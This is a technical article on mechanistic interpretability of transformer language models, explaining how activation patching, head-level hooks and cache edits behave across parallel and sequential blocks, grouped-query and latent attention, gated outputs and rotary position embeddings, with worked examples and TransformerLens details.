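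A sequential model has an edge from every head to the MLP in its own layer, but a parallel model does not. GPT-2 small, which is sequential, has 32,491 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately and include the embedding and the final output. Of these, 144 run from a head to the MLP in the same layer. Pythia-160M also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but its blocks are parallel, so its graph has 32,347 edges. A tool that keeps the extra 144 edges will patch a difference into the MLP's input that the model could never produce there, and will score an effect that no path in the model carries.

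In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had to account for parallel blocks when they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. They used ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time when patching them has little effect. They note that the graph must reflect the lack of interaction between attention and the MLP within a layer, and that the original ACDC code did not work on Pythia. AutoCircuit, another circuit-discovery library, has a setting for parallel blocks.

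Heads in different layers can still form circuits when each block runs attention and the MLP in parallel. *Talking Heads* (2024) applied path patching to Pythia-160M on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. It found evidence that head 6 in layer 6 influences head 5 in layer 9, much as in GPT-2, and that head 11 in layer 4 feeds the layer 6 head.

Running attention and the MLP in parallel reduces the number of steps that can follow one another. In a sequential block, the MLP can process information that attention fetched in the same block. A parallel model needs at least two blocks for these two steps. GPT-2 XL, with 48 sequential layers, can perform up to 96 successive steps, while GPT-J, with 28 parallel layers, can perform up to 28.

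In GPT-J and Pythia, the embedding entering block 0 depends only on the token, because these models handle position inside attention. The first MLP's output is therefore a fixed function of the current token, and patching it between two prompts has no effect at positions where both prompts have the same token. In GPT-2, the first MLP can also respond to earlier tokens.

### Comparing "attention at layer L" in Pythia and Llama

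When an experimenter patches the attention output at layer 10 in Llama, the measured effect includes the response of layer 10's MLP. In Pythia, the first MLP that can respond is in layer 11. The same equation defines the attention output in both models, but the effect of patching it includes different later computations.

Patching Llama's attention while holding the same layer's MLP output at its original value makes the measurement more comparable to Pythia's. This removes the MLP's response to the patched attention, which cannot occur within a Pythia layer because the two run in parallel. The match is still imperfect because Llama's MLPs were trained with attention output from their own layer as part of their input. For comparing whole blocks, resid_post is the better location because it includes both the attention and MLP outputs in either design.

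The same caution applies to single heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the largest average effect of any single head is about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.047 in Llama 2 7B. Llama's figure can include a response from the same layer's MLP. But Llama 2 7B also has more than twice as many heads, so the small gap is weak evidence about block design.

### The same causal analysis on both designs

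Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, ran the same patching experiment on GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. They took pairs of questions like "How much is 11 plus 7?" that used different numbers. For each layer and token, they copied the MLP or attention output from the first question's run into the second's and measured how far the probability shifted towards the first question's answer.

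They then summed log(1 + effect) across the MLPs and calculated the share from MLPs in the second half of the layers at the last token. As a control, they repeated this with pairs whose numbers differed but whose answers were the same. If the late MLPs mainly carried the answer, their share should fall in the control.

| Model | Block | Late MLPs' share, answers differ | Share, same answer | Accuracy on the task |
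|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | parallel | 40.2% | 4.4% | 67.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | parallel | 43.2% | 5.8% | 59.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | sequential | 36.1% | 7.5% | 97.2% |
| Goat | sequential | 33.5% | 7.4% | 85.6% |

The late MLPs matter in all four models, and their share drops sharply in the control, so this pattern evidently doesn't require a parallel block. The parallel models have shares 4 to 10 points higher, but the block is only one of several possible causes. The models also differ in training data and accuracy, and LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so Stolfo and colleagues had to restrict its answers to single digits.

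They also give one equation for all the models, in which the MLP receives the residual stream from before attention. This is correct for GPT-J and Pythia but wrong for LLaMA, whose MLP receives the stream after the attention output has been added. The patches are still well defined because they replace module outputs. But LLaMA's attention results include the response of the same layer's MLP, so they measure something different from the results for the other two models.

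In GPT-J, attention at the last token had its largest effect at layer 13, and the MLPs' effect peaked at layers 19 and 20. With parallel blocks, an MLP can't process a number until at least one layer after attention fetches it, but this constraint doesn't explain a gap of six layers.

Work on factual recall found a difference between the designs. Meng, Bau and colleagues added noise to the embedding of a subject such as "The Space Needle", which made GPT-2 XL less likely to complete the fact correctly. They then restored clean activations to see which ones made the correct answer more likely again. Across 1,000 facts, restoring ten neighbouring layers of MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs at that token raised it by up to 1.6 points.

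The experiment gave similar traces on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, again with a large role for MLPs at the subject's last token, but attention in the first few layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng, Bau and colleagues suggest that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that models with fewer layers must gather the subject's name more quickly. Layer count alone seems a weak explanation for GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers to GPT-2 XL's 48. The parallel block is a plausible cause, because it runs attention and the MLP in the same step, which gives GPT-NeoX 44 successive steps to GPT-2 XL's 96. But the models also differ in size and training data, so the traces can't show which difference is responsible.

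In a follow-up experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while keeping either the attention or the MLP outputs there corrupted. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted barely changed the results, but keeping the MLP outputs corrupted removed much of the effect in the early layers. Early attention activity therefore doesn't seem to carry the recalled fact.

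GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are closer in size. *Beyond Patching* (2026) traced how each model compares numbers and found that the computation was concentrated in two attention heads in GPT-2. In Pythia, it involved five heads in layers 5, 7 and 8 and an MLP component in layers 10 and 11. Because these heads and the MLP component are in separate layers, a sequential model could use the same arrangement, so the block design does not explain why GPT-2 does the task without the MLPs. Different circuits are also weak evidence of different mechanisms, since Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges, extracted from the same Pythia model, performed the same computation.

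## Head outputs, and heads that share keys and values

Circuit studies name single heads, such as head 6 in layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Standard model code has no module for a single head, and "head output" can mean any of three vectors:

```
z^h       = Σ_{j ≤ i} A^h_ij v^h_j      d_head numbers
result^h  = z^h W_O^h                   d_model numbers
share^h   = g ⊙ result^h / s            d_model numbers
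```

Here h numbers the heads, and W_O^h is head h's slice of the output projection. The share applies only to models, such as Gemma 2, that normalise attention's output before adding it to the stream. In the share's formula, g is that normalisation's learned scale and s is the root mean square of the attention module's output. In GPT-2 and Llama, the head result is what the head adds to the stream.

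### From z to the module's output

In GPT-2 small, rows 0 to 63 of W_O multiply only the numbers from head 0, rows 64 to 127 only those from head 1, and so on. Grouping the products by head gives:

```
module output = [z^0, z^1, …, z^11] W_O + b_O
              = z^0 W_O^0 + z^1 W_O^1 + … + z^11 W_O^11 + b_O
              = Σ_h result^h + b_O
```

The output bias b_O belongs to no head, so the attention module's output is the sum of the head results plus b_O. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) gives this identity in its notes on computing head results. The appendix of *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* derives it without the bias. That version is exact for GPT-J and Llama 2, which have no output bias, but in GPT-NeoX the sum of the head results differs from the module output by the constant vector b_O.

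GPT-2 also has a bias on the values. The attention weights sum to 1, so this bias adds the same constant to a head's z at every token. Zeroing z removes both this constant and the information the head moved between tokens, while replacing z with its average keeps the constant.

Computing head results by hand requires slicing the output projection matrix along the correct axis. PyTorch's linear layers store weights as outputs by inputs, while Hugging Face's GPT-2 code uses a layer class that stores them as inputs by outputs. The matrix is square in both GPT-2 small (768 × 768) and Llama 3 8B (4,096 × 4,096), so slicing the wrong axis raises no error. The mistake can be detected by summing the head results, adding any bias and comparing the total with the module output.

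Zeroing, scaling, averaging over prompts and copying from another run have the same effect whether the hook is on z or on the head result, because the step between them is linear. The location does matter when adding a vector. A head in GPT-2 small can only produce head results in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. An arbitrary 768-number vector or random noise added to a head result will mostly lie outside that subspace, which makes the experiment equivalent to ordinary residual-stream steering.

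The coordinates of z are also partly arbitrary. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) notes that a head's output depends on the product W_V W_O, not on either matrix alone. Multiplying a head's W_V by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, and its W_O by the inverse, changes every z but leaves every head result unchanged. The length of z is therefore a poor way to compare heads, a problem that the length of the head result doesn't have.

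### Splitting the contribution after a post-attention norm

Gemma 2's post-attention norm divides the whole sum of head results by one number, s, which is the same as dividing each result separately:

```
contribution = g ⊙ (Σ_h result^h) / s = Σ_h (g ⊙ result^h / s) = Σ_h share^h
```

The shares add up exactly to the layer's contribution, but each one depends on all the heads through s. Suppose a layer has two heads with results (3, 0) and (0, 4), and g is 1. Their sum is (3, 4), s is 3.54, and the shares are (0.85, 0) and (0, 1.13). Zeroing the second head leaves a sum of (3, 0), whose root mean square is 2.12, so the layer contributes (1.41, 0). Subtracting the second head's share from the stream instead leaves a contribution of (0.85, 0).

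Zeroing z and subtracting the head's share are different ablations. Zeroing z lets the model recompute s, so the measured effect includes the growth of the remaining heads' terms. Subtracting the share holds s at its original value, which isolates the head's own term but puts the layer in a state it would not reach by itself. Holding s fixed is the natural choice for attributing a logit to heads, because the terms then add up. Zeroing z is better for testing what the model does without the head. A paper on Gemma should report which ablation it used.

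TransformerLens computes head results by multiplying z by W_O, without applying the post-attention norm, so for Gemma 2 it returns results rather than shares. Its function for stacking head results can also return a remainder, which is the residual stream minus the sum of those results. On Gemma 2, this remainder includes the difference between results and shares, and the library gives no warning. The identity with `hook_attn_out` also fails wherever the library redirects that alias to the output of the post-attention norm.

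### Two published choices

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steer LLaMA models towards truthful answers by shifting the outputs of selected heads. They train one linear classifier (a probe) per head to tell true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by the probes' accuracy. The best probe in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3%. They then shift the outputs of the top heads along a direction associated with true answers at each step of generation. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

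Which tensor did they change? Their text describes the probed vector as the value that the head "will contribute to the residual stream", which suggests the head result. Their equations place the edit after attention has combined the tokens and before the projection back to the stream, and give the vector the width of a single head. The tensor is therefore z, with 128 numbers in LLaMA-7B. (In their notation, Q is the output projection and has nothing to do with queries.) In the notation used here, with σ the standard deviation of z along the direction θ and α a chosen strength, the edit is:

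```
new z^h          = z^h + α σ^h θ^h
change in output = Σ over selected heads of α σ^h θ^h W_O^h
```

The second line contains no activations. In LLaMA, which has no post-attention norm, the method amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer to the attention output. In Gemma 2, the same edit would have a different effect at each token, because s varies.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* uses the head result, which is each head's vector multiplied by that head's slice of the output projection, so it has the same width as the residual stream. The method averages each head's result over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. It then patches these averages, one head at a time, into prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, and selects the heads that do most to restore the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the selected heads' averages. The experimenter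 adds it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

With no examples in the prompt, adding function vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average residual stream from the same layer raised it to only 9.5%, so selecting heads made a large difference.

Each choice suits its method. Li and colleagues treat every head separately, so they don't need a common space, and 128-number probes take little compute to train. A function vector combines heads from several layers, and the z vectors of different heads share no coordinate system. In GPT-J each z has 256 numbers, so code could add ten of them without an error, but the sum would be meaningless. After multiplication by W_O, all ten vectors are in the residual stream's space and can be added.

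Only some steering directions can be converted from z to the head results. Li and colleagues compare the probe's weights with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. The difference in averages converts exactly, because multiplying it by W_O^h gives the difference that would be measured on the head results. But a probe trained on head results generally points in a different direction from a z probe's weights multiplied by W_O^h, even if both probes classify every answer identically.

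### Grouped-query attention

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* also covers Llama 2 70B, with 64 heads per layer. These are *query heads*. Each layer has only eight sets of keys and values, and eight query heads share each set.

This design, *grouped-query attention*, saves memory during generation by storing fewer keys and values for earlier tokens. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 *key-value heads* of 128 numbers each, so it stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token per layer. With 32 key-value heads, it would store 8,192. An older variant, multi-query attention, has a single key-value head per layer.

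The two kinds of head have separate numbering. With n_rep for the number of query heads in a group, query head h uses key-value head g(h):

```
n_rep = 32 / 8 = 4
g(h)  = floor(h / n_rep)                  g(13) = floor(13 / 4) = 3
z^h_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} A^h_ij v^{g(h)}_j
```

Query head 13 therefore shares key-value head 3 with query heads 12, 14 and 15. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) sets this order with PyTorch's `repeat_interleave`, which copies each shared vector four times before moving to the next. Repeating the whole list of eight four times would instead pair query head 13 with key-value head 5. That also gives 32 vectors, so someone who writes this step by hand can make the mistake without getting an error message.

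Each query head still has its own query, attention pattern, z and slice of W_O. The following table shows what a patch at token j changes within the layer.

| Overwritten tensor in Llama 3 8B | Place in Hugging Face's code | Query heads affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| query of head 13 | `q_proj` output, columns 1,664–1,791 | 13 | j |
| key of key-value head 3 | `k_proj` output, columns 384–511 | 12, 13, 14, 15 | j and later |
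| value of key-value head 3 | `v_proj` output, columns 384–511 | 12, 13, 14, 15 | j and later |
| z of head 13 | `o_proj` input, columns 1,664–1,791 | 13 | j |

(Between `q_proj` or `k_proj` and the dot product, Llama rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.)

If a patch changes the shared value at token j by Δ, the attention output at a later token i changes by:

```
Σ_{h = 12}^{15} A^h_ij Δ W_O^h
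```

Each of the four heads passes on the change in proportion to its attention to token j. If head 13 gives that token a weight of 0.6 and the others give it 0.01, the patch acts almost entirely through head 13. If all four attend to it, the measured effect is the sum of their contributions, which can cancel. A report of any value patch in such a model should therefore include the attention patterns. An experimenter who wants to intervene on head 13 alone can patch its z.

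Changing the hook in a script can change which heads an index refers to. The example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* ablates head 3 by setting `activation[:, :, 3, :]` to zero at `hook_z`. In Llama 3 8B, this removes query head 3. At `hook_v`, the same line zeroes key-value head 3, which zeroes the outputs of query heads 12 to 15 but not that of query head 3. An index of 13 would at least raise an error at `hook_v`, because that tensor has only eight heads.

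Some of the library's comments on this are misleading. The older base class for attention describes grouped-query attention as having fewer query and key heads than value heads, but it has fewer key and value heads than query heads. The grouped-query class labels the axis at `hook_k` and `hook_v` as `head_index` even when it holds key-value heads. Printing the tensor's shape shows how many heads the axis holds.

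### Ungrouping

TransformerLens' older model class has a setting, `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, that gives every query head its own copy of the keys and values. The TransformerLens source for grouped-query attention shows what it does in Llama 3 8B:

```
off   v = x W_V, using the 8 stored matrices     hook_v receives 8 vectors per token
      copy to 32 vectors, then weight by A

on    v = x W_V, using 32 expanded matrices      hook_v receives 32 vectors per token
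      weight by A
```

Keys go through the same two routes. The 32 matrices are copies of the eight stored ones, so the model gains no new parameters and its predictions stay the same, apart from rounding. However, a hook can change one copy without changing the others. If it replaces value 13 and leaves values 12, 14 and 15 alone, no change to the original model's eight value vectors can produce the same state.

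A hook further along in the original model can still produce the same effect. Changing head 13's copy of the value at token j by Δ adds A^13_ij Δ to that head's z at each later token i, and a hook on z can make the same addition in the original model. Similarly, changing one head's copy of a key amounts to changing that head's attention scores. Ungrouping is a convenient way to write these downstream edits.

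Ungrouping is legitimate when the question is which of the four query heads carry a difference in the value to the answer. Path patching always combines activations from different runs, and ungrouping lets it send the changed value through one query head at a time. Ungrouping also lets code written for GPT-2 run on Llama without new bookkeeping.

Ungrouped results do not show that head 13's value holds information that head 12's value lacks, since both are the same vector. Someone who finds that ablating value 13 alone removes a behaviour can reproduce the ablation in the weights by editing head 13's slice of W_O, but not by editing W_V, because the three other heads use the same stored matrix.

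Ungrouping also changes the number of head inputs. With separate query, key and value inputs per head, a layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 inputs before ungrouping and 96 after. Two papers could therefore report circuits of different sizes for the same mechanism. Gradient-based scores, which estimate a patch's effect from the slope of the output, are easier to reconcile because the score of a shared key or value is the sum of the scores of its four copies. The effects of real patches may not add up in this way, because later layers are nonlinear.

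A simple test of an ungrouped script is to patch all four copies at once and check that the logits match those from patching key-value head 3 with the setting off.

### Two names that changed between versions

TransformerLens has two implementations of attention: the older `HookedTransformer` components and the newer `TransformerBridge`, which wraps Hugging Face modules. They differ in two ways that matter for single heads.

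The number of heads in `W_K` and `W_V` depends on the TransformerLens class. The older class, documented in *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, stores one matrix per key-value head and expands them when a user asks for `W_K` or `W_V`, so for Llama 3 8B both have 32 heads. The newer class's reference gives the shape as `[n_heads, d_model, d_head]` but adds that TransformerLens "uses n_kv_heads for GQA", which makes the number of heads 8.

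`W_V[13]` therefore works in the older class and fails in the newer one. `W_V[3]` works in both but returns the matrix of key-value head 0 in the older class and of key-value head 3 in the newer. The following lines give the combined matrix W_V W_O for query head 13 in either version:

```python
n_rep = attn.W_O.shape[0] // attn.W_V.shape[0]    # 1 in the older class, 4 in the newer
W_V = attn.W_V.repeat_interleave(n_rep, dim=0)    # 32 heads in both
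W_OV = W_V[13] @ attn.W_O[13]
```

The older class creates a new expanded tensor each time `W_V` is read, so setting `attn.W_V[13]` to zero changes only a temporary copy. To change the model, an edit has to be made to the stored tensor, `_W_V`, and it then affects all four query heads that share those weights.

The meaning of the hook name `hook_result` has changed. In the older class, it is the head result as defined here, with shape `[batch, pos, head_index, d_model]`, and it fires only when the user turns on `use_attn_result`. The guide to the newer class, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, lists `attn.hook_result` as an old name for the attention layer's whole output, with shape `(batch, pos, d_model)`. A script that sets `activation[:, :, 13]` to zero runs on both tensors, but it removes head 13 in the older class and zeroes coordinate 13 of the layer's output in the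 newer one.

Even in the older class, `hook_result` does not receive separate head outputs when the weights are 4-bit. In TransformerLens' attention source, the code for this case multiplies the joined z vectors by the whole of W_O, which sums the heads before the hook is called. The library's test run of May 2026 did not run this code.

The contents of `hook_result` can also change within a single script. `compute_head_results`, a function that works with both implementations, checks whether the stored `hook_result` has a separate axis for heads. If the entry is the newer whole-layer tensor, the function replaces it with per-head results under the same name, so reading `hook_result` before and after the call gives tensors with different shapes and contents.

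The safest approach is to record z, which has the same definition in both classes, and multiply it by W_O afterwards. The older class turns head results off by default because they can fill a GPU's memory. Its method of computing them uses even more memory, because it multiplies every number in z by its row of W_O before summing over the 128 rows of each head. For Llama 3 8B, the intermediate tensor has 32 × 128 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, a 1,000-token prompt needs about 34 GB for this step in each layer.

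An ordinary matrix product for each head avoids the large intermediate. If the experiment needs only the effect on one direction u of the stream, such as the difference between two answers' unembedding vectors, it doesn't need the head results at all:

```
result^h · u = z^h · (W_O^h u)
```

The vector W_O^h u has 128 numbers and can be computed once for all tokens. In Gemma 2, the experimenter also has to include g and s.

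### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models save memory differently. In *multi-head latent attention*, the model compresses each token into a short vector and stores that instead of keys and values. With x for the normalised input and N for a normalisation, DeepSeek-V3 computes:

```
c_q        = N(x W_qa)              1,536 numbers
q^h        = c_q W_qb^h             192 per head
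c_kv, k^R  = x W_kva                512 and 64 numbers
k^h, v^h   = N(c_kv) W_kvb^h        128 and 128 per head
```

All 128 heads share k^R, the part of the key that carries position. The model stores only c_kv and k^R, which total 576 numbers per token per layer. Ordinary attention with 128 heads would store 32,768, because each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers each.

In GPT-2, an interpretability library can split x into three copies and let the user change only one, for example the copy that becomes keys. In DeepSeek, the queries come from c_q, the values and part of each key come from c_kv, and the rest of the key comes directly from x. Overwriting x therefore changes the queries, keys and values, and overwriting c_kv changes the keys and values of every head.

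TransformerLens therefore gives these models a separate block class without `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input`, `hook_v_input` or `hook_attn_in`. The properties `W_Q`, `W_K` and `W_V` are also missing, so a user has to work with the individual projections.

In Hugging Face's code, the output of `kv_b_proj` contains a separate value v^h for each head. This output holds 256 numbers per head, the key part followed by the value. An experimenter can overwrite one head's value there without ungrouping anything. Some fast inference code merges W_kvb into the neighbouring projections, so it never computes k^h or v^h as a tensor.

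The later locations are unchanged. Each head still has an attention pattern and a z of 128 numbers, and `hook_z` still points to the input of the output projection. Multiplying z by the head's slice of W_O gives the head result, but `hook_result` is again an alias for the whole layer's output.

### Models that gate z

Up to this point, z and the input to the output projection have been the same tensor. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, separates them in the quarter of its layers that use softmax attention. It computes a gate from the current token and multiplies z by it before the output projection:

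```
gate^h    = sigmoid(x W_gate^h)         one number between 0 and 1 per entry of z
u^h       = gate^h ⊙ z^h
result^h  = u^h W_O^h
```

The head results still sum to the module output, but a hook on the input of `o_proj`, the usual way to get z, returns the gated vector u. TransformerLens' default alias for `hook_z` points to the same input, so on such a model it would also return u unless the adapter redirects it.

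Zeroing z or u removes the head. Copying u from another run also copies that run's gate, whereas copying z keeps the current run's gate. A steering vector added to z is multiplied by the gate, which can shrink some of its entries almost to zero, while one added to u reaches W_O unchanged. An experimenter can recover z from module boundaries by recording u and dividing by the gate, but this loses precision wherever the gate is close to zero. In Hugging Face's implementation, `q_proj` outputs the gate together with the query, so a hook there receives twice as many numbers per head as the query contains.

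## Queries, keys and attention patterns under rotary embeddings

Llama, Qwen, Gemma and most other recent open models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, just before taking their dot product. "The key at position 9" can therefore mean the vector before this rotation (*pre-rotary*) or after it (*post-rotary*). Both vectors have the same shape, but patching each one tests something different.

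### How rotation encodes position

Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE) in 2021. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* (2021) derives them from the requirement that the score between a query and a key depend only on the two vectors and the distance between their tokens.

Take a head whose queries and keys have just two numbers. Rotating a vector u by an angle a gives:

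```
R(a) u = (u1 cos a − u2 sin a,  u1 sin a + u2 cos a)
```

The model rotates the query at position i by iθ and the key at position j by jθ, where θ is a fixed angle. Before scaling, their score is:

```
R(iθ) q_i · R(jθ) k_j  =  q_i · R(−iθ) R(jθ) k_j      rotate both vectors back by iθ
                       =  q_i · R((j − i)θ) k_j       add the two angles
```

The first step holds because rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. After the second step, the positions appear only as the difference j − i.

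An attention head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed, but it does not rotate values. With 128 numbers per head and the original base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn.

### Changing a token's position

GPT-2 instead adds a learned position vector to each token embedding before block 0, so an experimenter can change a token's position by swapping one position vector for another in the residual stream. Copying resid_pre of block 0 from position 5 to position 9 also copies position 5's vector.

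In Llama, the same copy carries only the token embedding, and every layer then rotates the resulting queries and keys for position 9. To change a token's position, the experimenter has to change the rotation angles, which Hugging Face's code allows through its `position_ids` argument. TransformerLens exposes their cosines and sines at `hook_cos` and `hook_sin`. A useful test of such code is to shift every token's position by the same amount, which should leave the logits unchanged apart from rounding.

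The residual stream of a rotary model can contain information about absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found an absolute-position component in all three architectures they studied. Replacing the embedding of the beginning-of-sequence token removed 40% of this component at early queries. Rotation alone can't supply this information because it depends only on the differences between positions. The information can come from the causal mask, which makes the first token attend only to itself. Copying a mid-layer residual stream from one position to another may therefore transfer some positional information, even in Llama.

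Some heads also rely heavily on the distance between tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* finds that Gemma 7B uses the rotation to build positional attention patterns. If a head attends to the previous token regardless of which token it is, patching its pre-rotary keys from another prompt should change little, so a null result would not show that the head is unimportant.

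### Four tensors called "the key"

Many recent models also normalise queries and keys before rotating them, which keeps the scores from growing too large. This *query-key normalisation* adds another candidate for "the key". In Qwen3, the sequence at position j is:

| Tensor | Equation | TransformerLens, older class | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| projected key | x W_K | `hook_k` | output of `k_proj` |
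| normalised key | N(x W_K) | output of the `k_norm` module | output of `k_norm` |
| post-rotary key | R(jθ) N(x W_K) | `hook_rot_k` | inner variable |
| cached key | depends on the library | normalised key | post-rotary key |

The first two rows are pre-rotary. In TransformerLens' older attention class, `hook_k` fires straight after the projection and `hook_rot_k` fires after normalisation and rotation. The newer class for rotary models keeps this order, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention module*. In models without query-key normalisation, such as Llama 3, the projected and normalised keys are the same tensor.

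Doubling a key at `hook_k` in Qwen3 has almost no effect, as with doubling a module output in Gemma, but doubling it at `hook_rot_k` doubles the attention scores for that key's token. In Llama 3, doubling the key at either hook doubles the scores.

OLMo 2 normalises the keys of all heads together, so changing one head's projected key also changes the other heads' normalised keys. Suppose that 32 heads have keys of equal length and an experimenter doubles one of them at `hook_k`. After normalisation, that key is 1.91 times its original length, and the other 31 shrink to 0.96 times theirs.

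Setting a key to zero leaves its token in the attention calculation with a score of 0, which may be higher than its original score. To hide the token, the experimenter has to set its scores to minus infinity.

Libraries differ in which key they cache for reuse during generation. Hugging Face's code rotates the keys before storing them. The older TransformerLens class stores them unrotated and rotates the whole list again at every step. This has two consequences for its hooks:

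- After a 100-token prompt, the next step gives `hook_k` one position and `hook_rot_k` 101, so the same position index can refer to different tokens.
- An edit at `hook_k` enters the cache and affects later steps. An edit at `hook_rot_k` changes the scores only for the current step, although the cached keys and values of later layers can retain its effects.

*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged, so comparing lengths can't show whether a saved key is pre-rotary or post-rotary. The first token's key can't show this either, because the rotation at position 0 is zero.

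### Copying a key from position 5 to position 9

Suppose an experimenter copies token 5's key into position 9 and measures its score with the query at position 12. The head has a single pair of numbers with θ = 10°, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. Without scaling, the score is cos(10° × d), where d is the distance between the query's and key's positions.

| Key | Rotation applied to it | Distance in the score | Score |
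|---|---|---|---|
| token 5's key in its own place | 50° | 12 − 5 = 7 | 0.34 |
| pre-rotary copy at position 9 | 90° | 12 − 9 = 3 | 0.87 |
| post-rotary copy at position 9 | 50° | 12 − 5 = 7 | 0.34 |

Copying position 5's key to position 9 before the rotary embedding is applied tests how strongly the head would attend to token 5's content if it stood at position 9. Copying the key after rotation gives position 9 the same score as position 5 for every query that can attend to both, which tests what happens when the head can't distinguish the two positions. In either case position 9 keeps its own value, so the edit changes how much the head reads from that position but not what it reads there.

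Copying a query or key between two prompts gives the same result before or after rotation if the source and destination positions match and any normalisation has already been applied. The results can differ when the prompts have different lengths, because the positions may not match. Left padding can also make a token's index in the tensor differ from its rotary position. TransformerLens corrects for this when it receives an attention mask.

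Hugging Face's standard modules don't expose the post-rotary key, but an experimenter can set it by writing a counter-rotated vector before the rotation. In the example, writing R(−4θ)k_5 at position 9 gives R(5θ)k_5 after the model's rotation. In Qwen3, this vector has to replace the output of `k_norm`, because normalisation could alter a vector written at `k_proj`.

Averaging over positions is safer before rotation. If the fastest-rotating pair holds (1, 0) at 100 consecutive positions, its pre-rotary average is (1, 0), but its post-rotary average has a length of at most 0.02. Mean ablation of post-rotary keys can therefore delete information that all the keys share.

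### Editing cached keys and values

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) tried to steer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by editing their caches. The steering direction came from 30 pairs of code examples, each with one example that was careful about errors and one that was sloppy. Pustovit subtracted the sloppy example's cached tensors from the careful one's, multiplied the difference by a strength α and added it to a fresh cache. Pustovit then measured how many defensive patterns, such as error handling, the models wrote in 15 coding tasks, on a scale from 0 to 9.

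Editing keys and values together broke the outputs, with coherence falling to 27% at α = 1. Editing only the values worked better:

| Model | No edit | Best value edit | Same examples as text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 1.93 (α = 2) | 3.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.47 | 2.47 (α = 1.5) | 3.80 |

All outputs stayed syntactically valid at these strengths, but at α = 3 only 20% of Qwen3-8B's outputs did. Editing only the middle third of the layers preserved the whole effect in Qwen and most of it in Llama.

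Pustovit blames the rotation for the failure with keys, because adding keys rotated for different positions gives a meaningless vector. That explanation requires the positions to differ. If all three keys come from position j, the rotation factors out:

```
R(jθ) k_base + α (R(jθ) k_good − R(jθ) k_bad) = R(jθ) (k_base + α (k_good − k_bad))
```

The sum is then an ordinary pre-rotary edit. Keys may also be fragile because their scores go through a softmax, where a moderate change can redirect most of a head's attention. Removing the rotation from each key, doing the arithmetic and rotating the result to its destination position would separate the two explanations. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds steering vectors to both the keys and the values of chosen tokens, so Pustovit's result doesn't rule out all key edits.

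*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) avoids the problem by swapping cached tensors at the same position. The study edited a single MLP number just before the model gave a numerical answer, which changed what the model was likely to write next but not the answer's first digit. It then swapped cached keys or values in layers 30 to 35 between runs with and without the edit. Swapping the values reproduced about 54% of the effect, and swapping the keys about 14%. Rotation can't explain this gap because the swapped tensors came from the same position.

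Pustovit also tested joining two separately computed caches, both of which started at position 0. On 200 questions that required combining facts, Qwen3-8B answered 78.0% correctly, compared with 84.0% when one pass computed the whole cache. Computing the second cache after the first restored accuracy to 84.5%. The six-point loss combines the effects of the wrong positions and of the second text never attending to the first. Rotating the second cache's keys forward by the length of the first would correct only the positions. A cache of unrotated keys, like the one in the older TransformerLens class, would not need this correction, because the library rotates the joined list from the start.

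### Models that rotate differently

GPT-J rotates only the first 64 of the 256 dimensions in each head's queries and keys, and Pythia rotates only the first quarter. The remaining dimensions contribute the same amount to the attention score at any distance, so in these models the choice between pre-rotary and post-rotary affects only the rotated part of the key.

Models also differ in which numbers they pair. GPT-J pairs neighbours, while GPT-NeoX and Pythia pair each number in the first half of the rotated part with its counterpart in the second half:

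```
8 rotated numbers, adjacent      (0,1) (2,3) (4,5) (6,7)
8 rotated numbers, half-split    (0,4) (1,5) (2,6) (3,7)
```

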